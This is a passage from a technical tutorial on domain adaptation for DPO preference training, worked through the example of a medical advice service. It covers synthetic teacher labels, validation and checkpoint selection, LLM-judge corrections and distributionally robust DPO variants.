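The very high win rates should be read with caution because the judge, GPT-5-nano, already preferred the kind of writing that pseudo-labelling taught the models. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 synthetic pairs for each of two tasks, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's response to the original in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. The models were therefore likely to score well whether or not human readers would agree.

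More importantly for the advice service, the study used target prompts and a stronger teacher but no human preference labels from the target domain. It shows that a developer may be able to do without those labels when the teacher's preferences are right for the target, but it does not show that a small labelled sample is enough. The developer can't know whether the teacher's preferences are right without asking some of the people the model is meant to serve.

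### The amount of synthetic data and the order of training

Reducing the synthetic data by 90% made little difference. DPO's target win rate fell from 78.50 to 77.08, and supervised fine-tuning, KTO and ORPO all did slightly better with the smaller set. But the full set was based on 287,000 news articles, so a tenth of it still contained tens of thousands of examples. The service's logs might eventually supply that many prompts. The 400 prompts in the target sample are less than 2% of that number, and the experiment did not test a set that small.

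The order of supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect. These are the results without a teacher:

| Order of training | Win rate on news summaries |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Reddit, then on news | 35.22 |
| Fine-tuning on news, then on Reddit | 56.40 |
| Fine-tuning on news, then DPO on Reddit | 56.82 |
| Fine-tuning on news, then on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 65.56 |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on news last erases summarising skills the model learned from Reddit. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model fine-tuned only on news scored 54.90 without having learned those skills. Something about training on Reddit and then news seems to have caused the damage, and repeated runs would show whether the effect is reliable.

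The gain of almost nine points between the last two rows is easier to explain. Fine-tuning on Reddit before DPO brings the model closer to the responses in the Reddit preference pairs. The original DPO recipe includes a similar step for downloaded datasets.

These experiments concern fine-tuning on example responses, so they don't show that finishing DPO with the clinicians' pairs is a mistake, but they are a reason to compare orders before choosing one.

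### The cost in variety

After pseudo-labelling, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO or ORPO gave almost the same summary every time. Their semantic diversity was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 after fine-tuning on human-written news summaries.

The summaries also became more alike across articles. Summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football all began "The article discusses" and went on to report what "the author" argued or described. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed this template, compared with about 0.2% of those written by people or by the model trained on Reddit. The teacher's rate was 10.5%, so the student seems to have copied the pattern without amplifying it.

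Consistency may be welcome in medical advice, but it would make later labelling less useful. When two sampled answers mean the same thing, clinicians have little basis for choosing between them, so their labels would be close to random. Using the synthetic pairs to train a reward model for GRPO preserved more variety, with a diversity of 0.25, and gave a target win rate of 80.19, slightly higher than DPO's.

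### A teacher that favours confident answers

Suppose the developer asks a large model to choose between pairs of answers from the service, and the teacher shares the forum's taste for confident answers. Before using its labels, the developer has it judge the 400 pairs that clinicians have already labelled:

| Pairs in the target sample | Number | Teacher agrees with the clinician |
|---|---|---|
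| One answer is clearly bolder | 100 | 38 (38%) |
| All others | 300 | 250 (83%) |
| Total | 400 | 288 (72%) |

Total agreement looks respectable, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 76%, but the teacher does worse than a coin toss on the pairs in the first row, where clinicians' judgement matters most. The interval for that row is 29% to 48%. The teacher chooses the bold answer on 70% of these pairs and clinicians on only 20%, which would produce 38% agreement if their choices were otherwise unrelated.

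If the developer overlooked this and had the teacher label 10,000 new pairs, about 2,500 would contain a clearly bolder answer, and the teacher would prefer it in 1,750. After adding the clinicians' 100 labels for such pairs, the bolder answer would still be preferred in 68% of them. The best-fitting model would favour bold answers almost as strongly as one trained on the forum. The prompts and answers would match the service, but the preferences would still be those of forum voters, and a judge with the same preferences would report an improvement.

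The simplest fix is to have clinicians label these pairs and use the teacher's labels only for the rest. The developer could also instruct the teacher to favour caution on health questions, then repeat the check on labelled pairs that were not used to write the instruction. Restricting the teacher requires guessing where it might go wrong, so it helps to read some of the disagreements first.

The developer can also correct for the teacher's errors without knowing their cause. To estimate how often clinicians prefer a given kind of answer, the developer takes the teacher's rate on all the pairs and adds the clinicians' rate minus the teacher's rate on the labelled pairs. For bold answers this gives $70\% + (20\% - 70\%) = 20\%$. If the labelled pairs are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however poor the teacher is.

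For a preference that clinicians hold about half the time, their labels on the 300 other pairs would alone estimate its rate with a standard error of 2.9 points. Adding 7,500 teacher labels and applying the correction reduces this to 2.4 if the disagreements go equally often in each direction, which makes the combined data equivalent to about 420 clinician labels. With 95% agreement, it would be equivalent to about 1,250, but no teacher can reach that level if clinicians often disagree among themselves. On the pairs with a bolder answer, the correction raises the standard error from 4 points to about 6, so the developer would do better to ignore the teacher there.

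The same correction applies to the DPO loss, but it is safer for measurement than for training. When the teacher and the clinician disagree about a pair, the correction term is $-m$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the clinician's choice. A flexible model could lower this term without limit by memorising the pair.

The developer can't use the 400 existing pairs to test the rule that Karouzos and colleagues used, because the rule always labels the teacher's answer as preferred and both answers in each pair come from the developer's model. To test it, clinicians would have to compare the two models' answers to perhaps 100 new prompts. If they chose the teacher's answer only 60 times, about two in five of the synthetic labels would be wrong. A teacher that writes confidently would probably do worse than that on health questions.

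## How much of the target sample should be held out for validation?

For every method so far, the developer of the advice service must choose settings such as $\beta$, the learning rate, the stopping point and the weight $\lambda$ on the target pairs. The developer must also decide whether to use the adapted model or keep one trained only on forum data. The stopping point matters because longer training can make a model worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports such over-optimisation consistently for DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

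A held-out target pair can inform these choices in two ways. We can use its label to compute the loss and ranking accuracy of any number of models without further labelling. Each model can also generate a new answer to the pair's prompt, but somebody then has to judge the new answers to obtain a win rate.

### Pairs that have already influenced the model

Target pairs give an unbiased test of a model only if they were not used to develop it. A pair used to set importance weights or select forum data fails this condition even if the model never trained on it, because an accidental pattern in its label can affect the model through the weights or the selection and then look like an improvement.

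The bias from testing on target examples that also guided training depends on how much information the method took from them. Counting health prompts extracts only one number, so the clinicians' labels remain almost as good for testing as before. Influence scores use an average gradient with one entry per model parameter, so they can pick up far more of the sample's noise.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a cleaner arrangement, in which the test prompts were not used in choosing the data mixture or in either of two DPO stages. The advice service should also keep all pairs from the same user on the same side of the split, since near-duplicates would otherwise appear on both sides.

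### Three ways to validate

The simplest option is a fixed split, with 200 target pairs for training and 200 for validation. In the earlier example of a single preference rate, training on 200 pairs instead of 400 raises the error of the best mix from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points if the forum rate is off by 5 points. If the forum rate is off by only 1 point, the error barely changes, because the best mix relies mostly on the forum data.

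Five-fold cross-validation uses every pair for both training and validation. The developer divides the 400 pairs into five groups of 80, trains five models that each leave out a different group, and tests each model on the group it left out. For each model, the developer must recompute any importance weights and redo any data selection without the left-out group. The developer then chooses the settings with the best average result and trains a final model on all 400 pairs.

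Comparing ten settings this way takes 50 DPO runs and a final refit. Two-stage training needs much less compute if the forum stage uses no target data, because all runs with the same forum-stage settings can start from the same forum-trained model. Three passes over 320 target pairs come to 960 training examples, so 50 short runs process 48,000, about as many as five passes over the forum data. The refit has no held-out pairs for deciding when to stop, so the developer has to take the number of steps from the earlier runs.

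The third option is to hold out forum pairs instead and weight them to match the service's prompts. With 2,000 held-out forum pairs and the earlier weights for health and other questions, the effective sample size is about 310.

| Method | Target pairs used in training | DPO runs for ten settings | Standard error of an accuracy near 50% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 200 | 10 | 3.5 points | Halves the target training data |
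| Five-fold cross-validation | 320, then 400 | 51 | About 2.5 points | Never tests the final model |
| Weighted forum pairs | 400 | 10 | 2.8 points | Relies on forum voters' labels |

Weighted forum pairs are a reasonable guide to the learning rate when only the prompts shift, but not to whether to adapt to clinicians. On the earlier health question, a model that predicts clinicians' preferences perfectly has a loss of 1.19 on forum labels, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts voters' preferences perfectly. Weighting by topic multiplies both losses by the same number, so the voter model would always have the lower loss, even though the target is clinicians' preferences.

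### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose the developer saves ten checkpoints during training and measures each one's win rate on 200 held-out prompts. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. If all ten checkpoints truly win half the time and their errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will be about 55% on average, which is 5.4 points, or about 1.54 standard errors, too high.

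Checkpoints from one run are similar, and testing them on the same prompts makes their errors more alike. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, which corresponds to two checkpoints having the same result on 90% of prompts, it falls to 2.4 points. A wider search has the opposite effect. Three values of $\beta$, three learning rates, four mixing weights and five checkpoints make 180 candidates, and the bias with independent errors would be nearly 10 points. (The general problem is old, and *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites related work from as early as 1998.)

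Choosing the top checkpoint is still sensible. Suppose the true win rates of the ten checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement errors are independent:

| Held-out prompts | Apparent lead of the chosen checkpoint over the average | Its true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 6.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 1.9 points |

The choice helps in every row, but most of the apparent lead is noise. To report an unbiased win rate, the developer needs a second set of prompts that was not used to make the choice.

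### How many comparisons would confirm a gain?

The most direct test of adaptation is to show judges one answer from the adapted model and one from the forum-trained model for each prompt. If the models are equally good, the adapted model should win 50% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54% at the usual 5% level, the number of comparisons must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46}}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}200.$$

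With 400 comparisons, the chance of detecting this 4-point gain is only about 36%, and with 200 it is about 20%. With 400, a result is also significant only if the measured win rate is at least about 55%, so any significant result in favour of the better model would overestimate a true gain of 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true gain would need to be about 7 points with 400 comparisons and about 10 with 200.

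Choosing which model to deploy requires less evidence than proving that one is better. If the true win rate is 54%, the adapted model will come out ahead in 95% of tests with 400 comparisons and in 87% of tests with 200. A developer who can easily switch models could reasonably act on such a result without calling it confirmed. More evidence would be appropriate if adaptation has safety risks, or if the forum-trained model is already in use and working well.

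These calculations suggest that the right split for the advice service depends on whether clinicians can judge more answers. If they can, the developer should take fresh prompts from the logs for the win-rate test. Almost all of the 400 labelled pairs could then go into training, with cross-validation to choose the settings. If no more labelling is possible, holding out about half is defensible. In the single-rate example, training on fewer pairs loses at most about one point, while a test on 100 pairs could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

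### Why a lower loss can mean worse answers

Validation loss and ranking accuracy are easy to compute from the existing labels, but neither measures how good the model's own answers are. Policies A and B from the earlier example had the same DPO loss of 0.59. If judges always like the third answer least, however, A would win 63% of comparisons against the reference policy (counting ties as half) and B would win 17%.

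Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give two reasons why lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. First, the loss covers responses in a fixed dataset and doesn't account for how often the model would write them, which separates A from B. Second, even with fresh responses from the current model, the loss measures how well the model predicts labels, not how often its responses win. They prove that, apart from rescaling the preference probabilities, win rate is the only measure consistent with both people's preferences and the frequencies of prompts and responses. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by something other than loss.

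The divergence also appears in experiments. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained the open model Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used GPT-4 to judge win rates on 500 responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the model moved further from the reference policy, win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on test pairs was still falling. Stopping at the lowest test loss would therefore have been too late. The experiment used a single small model and took its win-rate prompts from the training data, so the timing may differ elsewhere.

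Their ranking accuracy measures how often the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, whereas a positive DPO margin only means that training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. A pair can have a positive margin long before it is ranked correctly. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the ranking flips. When validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly had flipped.

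Loss is also unsuitable for choosing $\beta$, because $\beta$ is part of its formula. Policy A has a loss of 0.59 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.29 at $\beta = 0.5$, although its answers are the same. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) rates the configurations chosen by lowest validation loss on a scale from 0 (the best available) to 1 (the worst). Their average was between 0.50 and 0.62 for three summary scores, whereas a random choice would average 0.5 if the configurations were spread evenly along the scale. Tuning on a tiny model to save money is also risky, because selection by chat quality became reliable only above 0.6 billion parameters.

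Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), three models had their lowest validation loss near step 600, but two of them were most accurate at step 1,396. The experiment tested only four checkpoints because each test required running the whole agent on four benchmarks.

Checking the sign of the implicit reward on held-out preferred responses may catch the worst DPO checkpoints. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations and reports that a positive implicit reward on the preferred response was a better guide than margin or accuracy. A negative reward means training has made the preferred response less likely. The reward is 0.06 for policy A and −0.15 for policy B, so the check would reject B. It needs only the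 held-out pairs, but a positive reward doesn't guarantee good answers, and 16 configurations on one agent benchmark are limited evidence.

### The judge can reverse the choice

A win rate is only as relevant as the judge. The instruction to penalise engineering-style answers, which Karouzos and colleagues gave to a second, domain-aware judge, lowered some models' win rates on cooking questions and raised others'. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

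| Training | General judge | Domain-aware judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on engineering answers | 60.08 | 57.06 |
| Fine-tuning on cooking answers | 64.94 | 61.45 |
| Fine-tuning on engineering answers, then DPO on engineering preferences | 61.45 | 57.62 |
| Fine-tuning on both, then DPO on engineering preferences | 58.80 | 60.94 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on a teacher's cooking answers | 75.52 | 79.00 |

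The ranking of the two DPO models trained on engineering preferences reverses depending on which judge is used. A developer would leave cooking answers out of fine-tuning if they used the general judge, but include them if they used the domain-aware judge.

The source-only models' lower scores may not come from their engineering style, though. The model fine-tuned only on cooks' answers lost 3.5 points too, so the new instructions may also lower scores for some other reason. The human check by Karouzos and colleagues doesn't test this, because it compared the general judge with volunteers who needed no expertise in either field. On 60 pairs of answers per forum, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62–80% of the time, close to the 69–77% agreement among the volunteers.

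The study used fixed settings and tested the final checkpoint of each run, so the best-of-ten bias does not affect these numbers. However, some methods might have done better if they had been tuned individually.

### A rule validated for a different job

The validation task also has to match the eventual use. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied a language model that proposes engine designs, which must be feasible and have the right mass. One score predicted feasibility and another predicted how well a design met the mass target. The total score was the mass score plus $w$ times the feasibility score, and on a validation pool $w = 0.005$ worked best for picking one design out of 16.

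The validated weight worked well for picking designs. The study then used it to rank designs for 4,000 DPO pairs, and compared training on those pairs with training on pairs from a hard gate, a rule that first requires feasibility and then ranks by mass. After DPO, picking one design out of 16 succeeded 57.1% of the time with the validated weight and 75.8% with the hard gate. The study had predicted that the two would be within four points of each other.

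Picking the best design depends only on the top of the ranking, but a DPO pair also needs a rejected design from further down. With the validated weight, the two designs in a pair differed clearly in mass but hardly in feasibility, so the model learned little about feasibility from them. In a later test on programs for processing heart signals, validated weights performed within a point of the hard gate in three model families. But 80–99.5% of the pairs were the same under both rules, compared with 21% for the engines, and only one family performed well enough for the comparison to be informative.

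Suppose the advice service's developer tunes a reward model until it reliably picks the answer that clinicians like best out of 16. This is good evidence for using the reward model to pick answers. To find out whether it also makes good training pairs, the developer has to train a model on some of those pairs and test it.

### Adding model judgements to the clinicians'

Judging ten checkpoints on 200 prompts each would take 2,000 clinician comparisons. A language model could do this cheaply, and with 5,000 prompts from the logs the standard error of each win rate would be 0.7 points. But these win rates would be based on the language model's judgments, which may differ from clinicians'. They can still help narrow ten checkpoints down to two or three, provided that the language model's errors don't favour particular checkpoints.

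For the final test, the developer can combine both kinds of judgement with prediction-powered inference, which is the name for the correction in the teacher example. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that adjusts how much the model's judgements contribute. With $\hat p$ for a win rate, the estimate becomes

$$\hat p = \hat p_{\text{clinicians}} + \tau\,\big(\hat p_{\text{judge, all other prompts}} - \hat p_{\text{judge, same prompts}}\big).$$

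A value of $\tau = 1$ gives essentially the original correction, and $\tau = 0$ ignores the judge. The best $\tau$ is higher when the judge's choices correlate more strongly with the clinicians'. Suppose clinicians judge 200 prompts, the model judges those and 5,000 more, both choose the adapted model about half the time, and their disagreements go equally often in each direction:

| Agreement between judge and clinicians | Standard error, $\tau = 1$ | Standard error, best $\tau$ | Clinician comparisons this is worth |
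|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4.0 points | 3.3 points | 230 |
| 80% | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | 310 |
| 90% | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 520 |

With 68% agreement, the untuned correction is worse than using no judge, because clinicians alone would give 3.5 points. Agreement of 68% is realistic, since GPT-5.2 agreed with human choices on 68.34% of comparisons from a public dataset in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). Even with 80% agreement, confirming a four-point gain would take about 780 clinician comparisons, compared with 1,200 without a judge.

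Measured savings are similar. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human annotations of search results with judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations alone would have achieved. In a production system, 100 human labels were enough to identify the best of three variants, and a live test confirmed the ranking. The metric was the precision of the top four search results, so the saving for win rates could differ.

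Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates from a small labelled sample and then correct its verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests this on votes between pairs of chatbots, with a random tenth of the human votes as the labelled sample, or about 40 to 50 votes per pair. If $q_1$ is the chance that the judge chooses the adapted model when clinicians do, and $q_0$ is the chance that it chooses the other model when clinicians do, the corrected win rate is

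$$\hat p = \frac{\hat p_{\text{judge}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

When $q_0$ and $q_1$ are both 68%, the denominator is 0.36, so dividing by it makes any error in the judge's measured win rate almost three times as large. The developer also has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the models in the test, because a judge that favours long answers could be accurate on the stored pairs and much less accurate when only one of the two models gives long answers.

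Most of these methods assume that earlier results do not influence which prompts or models the clinicians see. If the developer keeps requesting comparisons until the adapted model is ahead, the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proposes a method for choosing which models to compare as results arrive. With only two models, fixing the number of comparisons in advance and drawing the prompts at random is simpler.

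## What can be done when the target sample is missing or unrepresentative?

Before launch, the developer of the advice service may have no target pairs at all. After launch, all 400 pairs might come from early users, or all the labels from clinicians at one hospital. Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to train for a shift that the developer expects but can't describe. It minimises the highest average loss over a set of distributions near the source distribution:

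$$\min_\theta \;\max_{Q:\; D(Q,\,p_S)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y_1, y_2, b)\big].$$

$D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution within radius $\rho$ of the source distribution. If the target distribution is in this set, its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss over the set. When $\rho = 0$, the method is ordinary training on the source data.

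### The worst case under a KL limit

Suppose the forum pairs have losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, and a distribution $Q$ gives pair $i$ the probability $q_i$ instead of $1/n$. The worst case maximises $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ while the KL divergence from equal weights stays within $\rho$. With a multiplier $\tau$ for that limit and $\nu$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, the Lagrangian is

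$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;-\; \tau\Big(\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) - \rho\Big) \;-\; \nu\Big(\sum_i q_i - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\log(n q_i) = \ell_i/\tau + \text{constant}$, so

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

Substituting these probabilities back gives the dual problem, which replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number:

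$$\text{worst-case loss} = \min_{\tau>0}\left\{\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big) + \tau\rho\right\}.$$

The number $\tau$ acts as a temperature. As the radius grows, the temperature falls and the weights go from nearly equal to concentrated on the pairs with the highest losses. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights in KLDPO. The developer sets the temperature directly, and each update lowers the weighted DPO loss.

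Mislabelled pairs have high losses too. Reversing the label on a pair with margin $m$ raises its loss by $m$, from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$. This multiplies its weight by $e^{m/\tau}$. If 5% of labels are mistakes and the model has a margin of 2 in favour of the better answer in every pair, the mistakes get 28% of the total weight at a temperature of 1 and 74% at a temperature of 0.5.

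The worst case may also look nothing like the target. A rise in the share of health questions from 10% to 80% has a KL divergence of

$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.9} = 1.36,$$

so the radius must be at least that large for the ambiguity set to include the service. But in the earlier example, losses vary far more within each topic (a standard deviation of 0.5) than between topics (averages of 0.65 and 0.45). If the losses within each topic were roughly normally distributed, the worst case at this radius would raise the health share only to about 18%. It would mostly favour high-loss pairs on any topic, and its average loss would be 1.30, more than twice the model's actual target loss of 0.61.

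### How well do KLDPO and Wasserstein DPO work?

A KL limit can only change the weights of pairs that already exist. Xu and colleagues also propose Wasserstein DPO, whose ambiguity set includes altered versions of those pairs. Computing the exact worst case is impractical, so they approximate it by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \lVert \nabla_{z}\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2},$$

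where $z_i$ is a numerical representation of pair $i$. The penalty is high when small changes to a pair would change its loss a lot.

Both robust methods were compared with DPO under preference shifts. In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on labels from a reward function that mostly favoured text expressing fear, and the test reward was then moved gradually towards anger. DPO performed best when the two rewards were similar but got worse as they diverged, while the robust methods stayed fairly stable. In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test objectives, three of which were not used in training.

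Their largest gains are harder to interpret. On general benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75% for following instructions after KLDPO, compared with 62% after DPO, and 22% on difficult maths problems, compared with 3%. It did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 36% after KLDPO and 44% after DPO. Jian and Yang later trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different data, and it scored 75.4% for instructions and 19.5% for maths. Much of KLDPO's advantage may therefore come from an unusually poor DPO run. The KLDPO temperatures for this model were also extremely low, at 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is only 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times as much weight, so KLDPO would learn almost entirely from the hardest pairs.

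The theory suggests that robustness also requires more data. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust methods' parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. These are upper bounds, and it is an open question whether robust DPO can achieve a better rate.

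### Limiting what can shift

An ambiguity set over complete pairs includes many shifts that will never happen. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that such a set makes training too conservative, because the worst case can put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses. One remedy is to limit which part of the distribution can change.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses prompt shift and measures distance by total variation. For each small batch of pairs, the method finds the worst-case weights within the radius. It does this by moving probability from the easiest pairs to the hardest one, which raises the average loss fastest. In a batch of 10 with a radius of 0.2, the hardest pair's weight rises from 10% to 30%, and the two easiest pairs drop to zero. At a radius of 1, only the hardest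 pair counts. However, the weights apply to complete pairs, not just prompts, so a pair with an ordinary prompt can gain weight because a mistaken label makes it the hardest in its batch.

Weighting whole groups avoids this. Xu and colleagues describe group robust preference optimisation, a 2024 method, as minimising a weighted sum of the DPO losses on separate datasets, with the weights chosen to make that sum as large as possible. For the advice service, the groups could be health questions and everything else. A single mislabelled pair has little effect on its group's average loss, so the method can't single it out. But a group whose labels are noisy throughout will keep a high loss and receive extra weight that doesn't improve training. AutoMixAlign reduces this problem by comparing each group's loss with that of a specialist model. The developer also needs to know the relevant groups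 in advance, and clinicians can't be one of them if none of the forum's labels came from clinicians.

For label uncertainty, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes DPO-PRO. It needs an estimate $q$ of how often people prefer the first response, for example from repeated votes. With a chi-squared limit on the change, the worst case has a closed form,

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)},$$

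kept between 0 and 1, with the sign that raises the model's loss. Suppose 70% of forum voters prefer the bold answer to a health question and the model agrees. At a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO trains as if only 55.5% preferred it, which lowers the best margin from 0.85 to 0.22. If every voter prefers the bold answer, $q(1-q)$ is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO, even though clinicians might reverse a unanimous vote.

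In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged responses from a small model trained on UltraFeedback. With accurate preference estimates, DPO's win rate was 43.8% and DPO-PRO's was between 40.3% and 43.2%, depending on the radius. When the training process reversed preferences with 60% probability, DPO-PRO's win rate was 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than DPO's.

A second experiment, on designing reward functions for a maternal health programme, suggests a larger loss of performance when there is no noise. DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the reward functions in the training data, while DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Robustness to noise doesn't explain why DPO-PRO did so much better with noisy preferences than with accurate ones. The dataset had only 190 distinct prompts, so chance may have played a large part.

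### TPO's three radii

Jian and Yang's TPO allows shifts in groups, prompts and labels at the same time, with a separate radius for each. Every training step has three parts:

1. Change each prompt's embedding (its numerical representation) slightly in the direction that most increases the loss.
2. Increase the weights of groups with high losses, within a total variation limit around their shares of the training data.
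3. Update the model to lower the weighted loss, including a penalty for label uncertainty.

The label penalty follows from a short calculation. The dataset records that $y_w$ beat $y_l$, but suppose the target's judges would reverse this with some probability $\varepsilon$, up to a radius $\rho$. Because reversing the label adds $m$ to the loss, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-m}) + \varepsilon\log(1+e^{m}) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \varepsilon m.$$

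When the margin is positive, the worst case is $\varepsilon = \rho$. When it is negative, reversing the label would lower the loss, so the worst case is $\varepsilon = 0$. The robust loss is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

For positive margins, its derivative is $\rho - 1/(1+e^m)$. The loss stops falling where this reaches zero, at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

| Share of labels that could flip | Margin with the lowest loss |
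|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | log 9 ≈ 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 |

With a radius of 0.1, training no longer rewards a margin above log 9, or about 2.2. For positive margins, the loss is the same as when labels are smoothed to 90%, as in GRAM. This stops DPO from continually widening margins, but the policy can still change a lot. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of log 9 allows the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

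Jian and Yang tested TPO on preference pairs built from a collection of emotional texts. They changed the mix of six groups, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, or changed the reward function behind the labels. These are the average accuracies for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent:

| Shift at test time | DPO | Group part only | Prompt part only | Label part only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
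| None | 86.87 | 84.90 | 85.93 | 85.64 | 86.95 |
| Group mix | 81.80 | 82.96 | 82.84 | 82.77 | 84.61 |
| Prompts | 83.17 | 83.46 | 84.69 | 84.30 | 85.47 |
| Preferences | 82.93 | 82.31 | 85.02 | 83.28 | 85.44 |
| All three | 82.60 | 82.06 | 84.37 | 83.24 | 85.25 |

Full TPO gained 2.3 to 2.8 points over DPO under every shift and lost nothing when there was no shift. But the separate parts don't work quite as the theory suggests. Under the preference shift, the prompt part helped far more than the label part. Under the group shift, the prompt part raised accuracy on the worst group by 4.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the group part. Perturbing the prompts may simply be a good general regulariser.

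Wasserstein DPO beat DPO under every shift on the Qwen model, but on a one-billion-parameter Llama model its average accuracy was below DPO's in all five settings. Synonyms are a mild form of prompt shift. A small change to the embedding of a question about sleep is unlikely to turn it into a question about laboratory results.

TPO's guaranteed error bound also shrinks slowly, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. Making the forum's 50 pairs about drug interactions a separate group would therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole model.

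### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, the ambiguity set doesn't include the target and the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is too large, the model prepares for shifts that won't happen. Mandal and colleagues provide useful evidence on this because they report results for every radius they tried. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 pairs from a mixed public dataset and tested it on held-out source pairs and two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. They also trained separate reward models on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of ranking tasks. The scores were:

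| Radius | DPO, source data | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench | Reward model, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not robust) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 56.2 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 46.4 |

The best radius was 0.8 on HHH Alignment, 0.4 on MT-Bench and 0.2 for reward models. Held-out source data would have been a poor guide to the radius for DPO, because performance on that data was best at 1.0, which gave the worst score on HHH Alignment, 4.7 points below ordinary DPO. In theory, a robust method shouldn't improve performance on the source distribution, so some of the gains probably come from concentrating on hard pairs and have little to do with distribution shift.

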